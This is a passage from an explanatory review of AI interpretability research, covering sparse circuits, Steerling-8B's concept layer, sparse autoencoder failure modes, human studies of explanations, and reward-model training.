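Suppose there are 20 tokens, $qk_j$ is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for the others, and the values are +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for anything else. The opening mark gets about 95% of the weight, so the output is about +0.95 if it is a double mark and −0.95 if it is a single mark.

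A reader can follow every step of this circuit, but its parts may also do other things. The neurons and attention-head parts it uses have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task needs only nine of them.

Gao and colleagues also interpreted a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This explanation implies that the model should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 20 tokens they give 0.1, the same as one bracket among ten. When they tried long nested lists, the model did start to predict one bracket instead of two. They also got it to predict two brackets instead of one by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list.

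These failures are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because the researchers predicted them from the explanation. The long lists also caused dense models of similar ability to fail, so the sparse model may have learned a method that ordinary models use too. However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The third, which tracks the type of a variable, was only partly interpretable.

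### The cost of sparsity

When a model's total size is fixed, making it sparser by removing more weights makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues call this trade-off the capability-interpretability frontier, and it falls like the curve DARPA drew.

Larger models improve the trade-off between performance and interpretability. If the total number of weights grows but the number of non-zero weights stays the same, the loss falls and the circuits shrink. One reason is that training can choose from more positions for the non-zero weights. With one million non-zero weights, a choice among a billion positions can carry about 3.3 million more bits of information than a choice among 100 million. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average.

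Developers can improve both performance and interpretability, but only by using more computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because the training program still calculates an adjustment for every weight, including those it will set back to zero. Many neurons also stop contributing during training. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the computing power needed, but they think that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way.

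Gao and colleagues also could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers warn that complex behaviour in more capable models might need enormous circuits, or have no simple description at all.

One possible way around this trade-off is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and Gao and colleagues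 describe both results as preliminary.

### Testing one weight at a time

A small circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters on any text similar to the training data.

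The researchers removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 candidate rules from those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a letter". To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the change in predictions this reversed. They also restored it only where the rule did not apply, which should reverse almost none of the change if the rule is correct.

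Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss by 0.008, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply lowers the loss by 0.001, so the inverse of the rule recovers 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. A rule passed if it scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of the text.

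Picking the best of 100 rules overstates how good the winner is, for the same reason that picking the model with the highest proxy score does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the winning rules again on ten new samples of text, and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high:

| Share of non-zero weights that passed | Text used to write the rule | Robust on new text |
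|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models by another researcher, Drori, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. Sparsity made individual weights about six times as likely to pass. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed.

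Even so, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model did not pass the robust test. A rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that Drori's design, which combines a sparse core with a dense output layer, loses less performance than a fully sparse model, so some of the loss that Gao and colleagues found may be avoidable.

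### How Steerling-8B uses concepts

Guide Labs took a different approach, based on concept bottlenecks. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, then uses only those concepts to produce its output. For example, a model might decide whether a photograph shows a wing, a beak and feathers before it predicts a bird. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by a separate group (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), explains that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards useful information that the named concepts do not cover. Hybrid models add a side channel for that information, which improves accuracy but leaves part of the prediction unexplained.

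Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, is a hybrid. Most of it is a transformer that fills in missing tokens, working through the text in blocks. The transformer produces a list of numbers, $h$, for each token. Normally, the final layer would use $h$ directly to score every possible token. In Steerling-8B, a concept layer first divides it into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

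The first part, $\hat k$, comes from 33,732 named concepts, such as topics and tones of writing. The second, $\hat u$, comes from 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score for a token $y$ divides in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k\;+\;W_y\cdot\hat u\;+\;W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

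where $W_y$ is the final layer's list of weights for that token. In a hypothetical example, the word "goal" might get a score of 4.5, with 2.0 from a named concept for football, 0.5 from one for news reports, 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The division is exact, unlike a post-hoc explanation that only approximates what the model does.

The names come from an automated system that labelled about 11 billion passages. The labels say only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so training combines the model's predictions for the individual tokens. If $k_t$ is the predicted probability that token $t$ expresses a concept, the probability for the passage is

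$$1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for three tokens, the passage gets 0.6, which is compared with the label during training. Other loss terms encourage the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, without repeating information.

Since the concepts are part of the calculation, people can also use them to change the model's output. Madsen and colleagues added random concepts to the model's activations and had another language model rate how strongly the resulting text expressed each one, from 0 to 2. The average rating rose from 0.03 to 1.07, but the text became slightly less fluent, and about a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. After further training, which included practice with added concepts, the average reached 1.25. These experiments are stronger evidence than the division alone because they test whether a concept has the effect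 its name implies.

### How much the concept layer costs

To estimate the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without a concept layer, using amounts of computing power that varied by a factor of about 1,000. They did this both for diffusion models like Steerling-8B and for ordinary language models, which predict one token after another. For each kind of model, they fitted a curve of the form

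$$L^*(C)\propto C^{\alpha}$$

where $L^*(C)$ is the lowest loss achievable with computing power $C$. For ordinary language models, $\alpha$ was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. Ten times as much computing power therefore lowered the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. The difference was in the same direction for diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer imposes a small, fixed cost instead of one that grows with scale.

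The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. Taken literally, the curves imply that models with a concept layer would eventually overtake the others, but Madsen and colleagues suggest that the smallest models distort the result. They used the same set of concepts at every size, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The experiments give no sign that the performance penalty grows as models get larger, but they do not show that it stays constant.

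At full size, the comparison is with models from other developers, which trained on two to 16 times as much computing power:

| Average benchmark score | Steerling-8B | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 51.6 | 57.8 |
| After instruction training | 33.6 | 45.4 |

Before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling-8B scored about 11% lower than the average of six other models. This matches the claim by Madsen and colleagues that it scores within roughly 10% of its peers. After instruction training, it scored 26% lower than the average of five models on a harder set of benchmarks. In both comparisons, it scored higher than the oldest model, LLaMA2 7B, but far lower than the best.

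It is hard to tell how much of either gap comes from the concept layer. The other models were trained with more computing power, which usually improves performance. For much of Steerling-8B's training, the program also hid too many tokens, and the model's scores on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter from their peak before later training reversed the decline. A matched model of the same size without a concept layer would be a better comparison.

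### What passes through the concept layer

The concept layer may reduce performance so little partly because it does not have to remove any information. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts add up to the original $h$. After training, the final layer therefore receives the same $h$ as it would without the split. During training, some of the residual was randomly dropped to encourage the model to rely on concepts instead.

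The trade-off reappeared when Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters. Every prediction then had to come from named or unnamed concepts, as in a strict bottleneck. The model scored about 31% on a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, compared with 36% for the version with a residual, and its loss was clearly worse throughout training. They kept the residual because of this "large, persistent capability penalty".

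In Steerling-8B before instruction training, concepts supplied 87.6% of the total contribution to the scores, and the residual supplied the other 12.4%. But the 87.6% includes unnamed concepts, so named concepts contributed less than that. Because the concept layer is at the end of the network, it can show that a concept for football raised the score of "goal", but not how the transformer identified football as relevant. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

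Guide Labs also chose the measures of interpretability, and these are proxies. There are four:

- how accurately the model predicts the concept labels;
- how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap;
- how much concepts contribute to the scores;
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its name, as rated by a language model.

All four measures improved with computing power in the smaller models, which is the basis for the company's claim that larger models become easier to understand. However, training directly rewards the first two measures and encourages the third, so these improvements show that the training works as intended, but not that people understand the model better. The names were also tested separately. People who saw lists of words associated with concepts rated the automated names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.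 This suggests that the automated names describe the concepts well, but experiments like those in the next section are needed to test whether they help people understand a prediction.

The measures can also move in different directions. After instruction training, concepts contributed more and the words associated with them matched their names slightly better, but the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled. Removing the residual raises the contribution of concepts to 100% by definition, without making any of them more meaningful.

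Benchmark scores do not reveal such problems. In a concept bottleneck, ordinary training can push extra information into a named concept, which researchers call leakage. For example, a concept named "sports" might also come to carry information about gender. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training. In a smaller model, when they phased out this replacement early, benchmark performance stayed the same, but the match between concept names and words was only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept the replacement for half of the predictions.

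### Why the two results are compatible

Gao and colleagues restrict the calculations throughout the network, while Madsen and colleagues leave most of the transformer as it is and label the result near the end. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, the two groups chose very different sets of interpretable models. Very few transformers have 99.9% of their weights at zero, so a search limited to those, like Gao and colleagues', can easily miss the most capable ones. Madsen and colleagues' requirement excludes very little, because almost any transformer's final numbers can be divided into concepts and a residual.

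The two methods also reveal different things. Readers can follow how the string circuit reaches its answer and predict when a similar circuit will fail, but the circuit handles only a simple task in a small model. Steerling-8B's concepts cover almost any subject, and they show what contributes to a prediction without showing the reasoning behind it. The small loss in performance from adding the concept layer is therefore not evidence that developers could make the rest of the network readable with a similarly small loss.

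### Sparse autoencoders and sparsity as a target

Both methods require a new model. A more common approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an existing one, which makes it a form of post-hoc explanation. The autoencoder converts the activations $h$ into a much longer list of features, $z$, most of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct $h$ from them. The hope is that separating the activations in this way undoes superposition, so that each feature represents one concept. A simple version minimises

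$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. Sparsity is a proxy for interpretability here, and the training program optimises it directly, so Goodhart's law applies.

One result is feature absorption, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders in their survey of the field. A simplified example shows why the penalty encourages it. Suppose a network represents "animal" by a direction $a$ and adds a perpendicular direction $d$ of the same length, 1, if the animal is a dog. Text about dogs then produces the activations $a+d$. An autoencoder could represent this in two ways:

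| | Features active for a cat | Features active for a dog | Penalty for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "animal" | "animal" and "dog" | $2\lambda$ |
| Absorbed feature | "animal" | "dog" only | $1.41\lambda$ |

In the absorbed version, the "dog" feature points in the direction $a+d$, so it also covers what dogs have in common with other animals. Its activation is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower penalty, so training favours it.

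The feature then looks like "animal" in most examples but does not activate for dogs. A similar gap could be dangerous if, for example, a developer relied on a feature to detect deception and it missed one common kind. The sparsity score would not reveal the gap, because the gap improved the score.

Another weakness is that the loss does not measure whether the network uses the features, or whether it has learned anything at all. An autoencoder can minimise the same loss on the activations of a network with random weights, so a low loss alone does not show that the features describe something the network learned.

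Even tests that go beyond the loss may not distinguish good features from arbitrary ones. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on two common kinds of test. One measures whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, and the other whether changing features has the intended effect on the output. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also learned different features. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that post-hoc methods are weak, but Barez and colleagues also list instability between training runs as a known problem.

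Researchers can check for missing features more directly when they know what a network should represent. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a research report on OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, in which sparse autoencoders found only nine of 180 features that describe the board state.

Weight-sparse models are also subject to this pressure. Limiting the number of connections does not limit how much information each one carries, and Gao and colleagues found that some features carry information in the size of their activation, not just in whether they are active. In the bracket circuit, for example, one channel represents how deeply a list is nested. That channel is easy to interpret because depth is one quantity, but a model could also encode less closely related information in a few numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore describe circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability",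 and checked their three circuits by hand.

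## Experiments on how well people understand models

Most of the comparisons so far measure interpretability by a model's type or size, not by whether people understand it. In experiments, interpretable models have usually helped people less than researchers expected. People who do well on one test of understanding can also do badly on another.

### Three grades of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of interpretability into three grades:

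| Grade | Who takes part | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help | High |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Volunteers predict a model's output | Moderate |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the leaves of a tree | Low |

An application-grounded test measures whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, such as finding more errors or reducing discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. These tests give the strongest evidence about a particular use, but experts' time is expensive, and a result for diagnosing pneumonia may not apply to loans.

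Human-grounded tests often use forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if the model rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, the correct prediction is rejection. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would change it, such as a higher income. Researchers can also ask people which of two explanations is better, but this measures only how good the explanations seem.

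Functionally grounded tests replace people with a formal proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy works. They also accept them for methods that are still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. The benchmarks of trees and GAMs mostly rely on tests of this kind, so their conclusions depend on whether people find such models easier to understand.

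### Trees, formulas and random forests

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education models predicted whether a Portuguese pupil would fail the final year of school. The housing models predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

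Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest. Some saw the forest with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. For each model, participants did three things:

- They predicted its output for one pupil or house.
- They named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.
- They rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

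Neither survey found a significant difference between interpretable and black-box models on the two tasks. But people in both surveys rated the interpretable models as more confusing than the black boxes, and those in the housing survey also rated their understanding of them lower. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by reporting no difference on any of the four measures.

People did poorly partly because they misread the trees. Many assumed that the feature tested first, at the root, was the most important, and others chose a feature from the bottom of the tree. But a tree may test another feature several times further down. If the first test removes 60 errors and two later tests of another feature remove 50 and 40, the other feature matters more overall. In the housing survey, 76 people saw the tree, and 74 of them split their votes 30, 24 and 20 among three features. Of the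 84 people who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the same feature.

The linear formula's weights, by contrast, made the most important feature easy to identify, but people were relatively bad at predicting the formula's output for a particular house, which requires some arithmetic. Bell and colleagues conclude that an explanation of the whole model may not help with a single case.

They also suspect that too much information confused people. About a third of the responses reported confusion, and confused participants in the education survey were worse at predicting the output, except when they saw the model that came with the least information, the random forest without SHAP. However, people may report confusion because they find a task hard, so this doesn't show that the extra information caused their mistakes.

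The results do not show that black boxes are as easy to understand as interpretable models. Every participant saw how important each feature was to the model, so even the random forest without SHAP came with a kind of explanation. Each participant also did each task only once per model, which gave about 160 answers per kind of model in each survey. With so few answers, a difference of up to about ten percentage points could easily go undetected.

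Averaging over types of model also hid some differences. In the housing survey, people were significantly worse at predicting the random forest without SHAP than the decision tree. Another problem was that participants in the feature task saw one pupil or house but had to name the most important feature for the whole model, and some answered for the individual case instead.

### Visible models and their mistakes

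Someone who uses a model also needs to know when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments on this with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. In the first three experiments, some saw a model with two features (the flat's size and number of bathrooms) and others saw one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction.

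The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for nearly all the flats in the test. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how they presented the model, not from how accurate it was. If $m$ is the model's price, $u_m$ is a person's guess at the model's price and $u_a$ is the person's own estimate of the sale price, the two main measures are

$$\text{simulation error}=|m-u_m|,\qquad\text{deviation}=|m-u_a|$$

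A low simulation error means the person can predict the model's output. A low deviation means they follow the model's predictions. This is sensible for ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than people, but not for flats where the model is badly wrong.

People were best at predicting the two-feature model whose weights they could see. The groups' average simulation errors differed by up to $129,000, for flats that cost $1.2 million on average. But people who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, so showing more of a model does not always make it easier to predict.

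Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. With any of the models, participants estimated the prices of ordinary flats better than people without a model, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. The third experiment checked this with another measure, the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_a^{(2)}-u_a^{(1)}|}{|m-u_a^{(1)}|}$$

Here $u_a^{(1)}$ and $u_a^{(2)}$ are a person's estimates before and after seeing the model's predicted price. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. Again, people gave no more weight to the visible two-feature model than to the eight-feature black box.

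The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected a clear overestimate less than people who could not. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced the flat at $1.5 million. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average.

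The same thing happened in the second and fourth experiments, but not in the third, where people had estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among these participants, those who saw the weights corrected the price about as much as those who did not. The researchers infer that the details of the model had distracted people from the details of the flat. This fits all four experiments, although the researchers did not measure attention directly.

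This is evidence against Doshi-Velez and Kim's assumption that people who see a model's reasoning will notice problems nobody listed in advance. People could see the faulty rule, a fixed sum for every bathroom, and this made them less likely to correct the price. The warning helped, but somebody had to know which flats needed one, so warnings are little use against problems nobody has foreseen.

The participants were lay people paid between $1.00 and $2.50, and they used only linear models. An engineer with several hours to check a model might do better. But expertise does not guarantee better results, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused both SHAP and a popular tool for building GAMs.

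### Explanations that are partly wrong

Researchers often score post-hoc explanations on how faithfully they reflect the model, assuming that more faithful explanations help people understand it better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying how accurate the explanations were.

The 200 participants had to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Each graph combined a random line with either a peak, which made it class A, or a valley, which made it class B. The random line had peaks and valleys of its own, so people needed a heatmap to find the one that determined the class. The four groups saw heatmaps whose highlighted region overlapped the right part of the graph by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Finally, they described the pattern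 they thought the AI used.

| Overlap | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a slight improvement. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more.

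They interpret this as a threshold below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. But guessing would give 50%, so people in the 70% group had little room to do worse. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the inaccurate heatmaps were useless or drew people's attention away from the right part of the graph.

Even perfectly correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly. Someone guessing would do this well about 0.6% of the time, so nearly all 23 must have learned something about the AI. Yet only 12 of them described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two described none.

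Some of these people may have understood the pattern but found it hard to put into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule. Both groups would pass a test of understanding that only measured prediction. Such a test may be enough for someone who only needs to anticipate the AI's decisions. But an auditor who can predict a lender's decisions and is wrong about the reasons cannot judge whether those reasons are lawful.

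People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor substitute for either test. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, where predictions were barely better than guesses, 37% agreed. Ratings were related to accuracy mainly among people who had correct heatmaps and predicted well. This supports Lipton's worry about developers who tune explanations until users feel satisfied.

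Baer and colleagues used an artificial task and no real model, which let them set the accuracy of the explanations exactly. Real methods make other kinds of error, such as highlighting several irrelevant regions at once, so developers cannot use the percentages in this experiment as a standard for their own explanations.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are expensive. The flat payments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' four experiments totalled about $7,300. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as participants instead, and its main set of 24,560 tests cost around $7.

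ConSim tests explanations of text classifiers, such as a model that reads short biographies and predicts each person's profession. The explanations describe the classifier's internal activity in terms of concepts, much as sparse autoencoder features do. Each test has three phases:

1. The language model, called the simulator, reads a description of the task and sometimes a summary of the concepts that matter for each class.
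2. It usually sees examples of the classifier's predictions, sometimes with explanations of them.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of the simulator's predictions that match the classifier's. Different simulators ranked the explanation methods consistently. Poché and colleagues present this as a way to run large comparisons and decide which methods are worth testing with people. They do not regard it as a replacement for such tests, though they cite earlier work in which language models' results correlated with people's.

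A September 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found that the simulators may hardly need the explanations. The classifier was right on half of each test set, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. But simulators that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it gets all the other cases right. Simulators can probably do this without any information about the classifier, because the same texts mislead both.

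Adding examples and explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions and usually raised the scores only slightly. The gains were clearest on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators had more trouble solving the task on their own.

ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0" to prevent this shortcut, but this created another one. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation to the test, which gave the name of the predicted class as the only concept. The simulator could use it to work out that Class 0 meant "surgeon", but not how the classifier recognised surgeons. It scored higher than every real method in the test. A developer who optimised explanations for this score would be rewarded for revealing the hidden names.

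The simulators in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were much weaker than the best language models of 2026. A stronger simulator might use explanations better, but it would also solve the task better without them. The follow-up does not prove that simulators ignore explanations. It recommends using difficult or unfamiliar tasks, testing more cases where the classifier is wrong, and always comparing methods with an explanation that only leaks the label.

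Baer and colleagues describe an earlier study of image classification in which participants often succeeded despite poor heatmaps, probably because they could recognise the pictures themselves. Baer and colleagues therefore chose abstract line graphs, which people cannot classify from everyday knowledge.

### Can researchers check interpretability without people?

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that part of interpretability needs no experiments with people. They say someone must first decide what makes a model interpretable for a certain kind of user. Whether a particular model meets that standard is then a mathematical question with an objective answer.

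They work this out for a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to think. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions:

- The concepts mean the same thing to the model and the user.
- The model's predictions depend only on those concepts.
- The model combines the concepts in a way that is simple enough for the user to follow.

They turn each condition into a property that researchers can test. For the first, let $c^{h}(z)$ be the degree to which the user thinks a concept applies to an object $z$, and $c(z)$ the model's score for the same concept. If a change $g$ always increases the user's score, it should also increase the model's:

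$$c^{h}(z)<c^{h}(g\cdot z)\ \text{ for all } z\quad\Rightarrow\quad c(z)<c(g\cdot z)\ \text{ for all } z$$

If a model uses "size" as people do, anything that makes an apple larger should raise its score for "size". Barbiero and colleagues tested the concept "red" in three models that process both images and text, using copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red. The models often ranked the copies wrongly, and two of them could change their answer when the images swapped places. This is a good argument for formal tests, because they can show without a survey that a model does not use "red" as people do.

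The second condition is scored from 0 to 1, where 0 means the predictions depend only on the chosen concepts. Barbiero and colleagues applied it to Steerling-8B, leaving its unnamed concepts out of the calculation. The score fell below 0.1 once they included about 500 of the roughly 33,000 named concepts. They accept that 500 is still too many for a person to inspect. When they allowed only 16, the model's predictions got worse. A developer can use the test to find out how many concepts a prediction depends on, but not how many a person can cope with.

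The weakness of the formal approach is that the validity of its results depends on the chosen conditions. Barbiero and colleagues judge that decision trees and linear regression meet none of the three conditions, because these models don't ensure that their inputs match human concepts. Rudin, however, recommends such models for data whose features already have clear meanings. They could agree on every calculation and still disagree about which models are interpretable.

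Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee that people will understand the model. Many of Bell and colleagues' participants misread a small tree with familiar features, which would seem simple enough to follow. Barbiero and colleagues agree that researchers should assess the choice of conditions in studies with people, and that such studies could refute a claim that people can predict a model. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, Barbiero and colleagues' method is a functionally grounded test, with a proxy that they derive from explicit assumptions rather than choose for convenience.

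They also conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", and state that their interpretable language models match ordinary ones. Their detailed results are less favourable. They trained small models on simple stories and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, as in Steerling-8B, closed most of the gap. But when they switched off the residual in their best model, it did about as badly as the concept-only model, so the improvement came from the part of the model that the concepts do not explain.

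### What researchers can measure, and for whom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think nobody can measure interpretability directly, because it depends on people as well as on the model. But researchers can measure what people can do with a model. They can count how often people predict its output correctly, see how far people correct a wrong price, and check people's descriptions of the rule when the researchers already know it. Researchers have no obvious way to combine these results into one score, since a change that improves one can make another worse. For example, showing people the two-feature model's weights helped them predict its output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

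The results are also specific to the people and tasks studied. In Bell and colleagues' surveys, for example, the linear formula helped people name the most important feature but not predict the output for a particular house. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well the method helped people do the task. They expect the results to depend on whether users need to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time they have, and how experienced they are.

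Most of that table is still empty. Participants in the experiments by Bell et al. and Baer et al. typically spent about ten minutes on the task and had no stake in the model's decisions. None of the experiments gave experts several hours with a model to see whether they could find a hidden safety fault or a form of discrimination that nobody had told them to look for. Neither forward simulation nor a formal test measures that ability.

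## Training experiments on safety and readable reasoning

Developers also train language models towards goals that nobody can fully measure, including safe behaviour and reasoning that people can follow. They have to use proxies, and experiments show that as the proxy score improves, models often get closer to the real goal at first and then move further from it. But some training has improved behaviour even in situations very different from the training data.

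### Goals with an automatic test

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, or run a program on test cases and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Developers use such checks for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this method depends on a known correct result.

In one common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

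$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct. Test cases are weaker evidence because a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. Neither check measures whether a person can follow the proof or program.

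There is no such test for choosing a research direction or advising a patient. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR added tasks that need judgement to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few tasks, but this is what one would expect if models improve fastest where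 training can use an automatic check.

### How a reward model replaces human judgement

When no automatic test exists, developers can use RLHF, in which a reward model stands in for people, who could not rate the millions of answers that a language model produces during training. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this for thousands of prompts.
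2. They train the reward model to give each answer a score, $r$, so that the preferred answers tend to score higher.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Alternatively, in best-of-$n$ sampling, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

In step 2, the difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

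$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

A one-point difference implies a probability of 73%, and a two-point difference implies 88%. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of the choices people made.

The method is attractive for goals that are hard to define because nobody has to say what makes an answer good. But the reward model learns only from the comparisons in step 1. As training changes the language model, it produces answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

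### When a rising score stops meaning better answers

To measure this effect, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of answers, which is expensive to get from human judges. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, which had six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, then optimised language models against the proxies.

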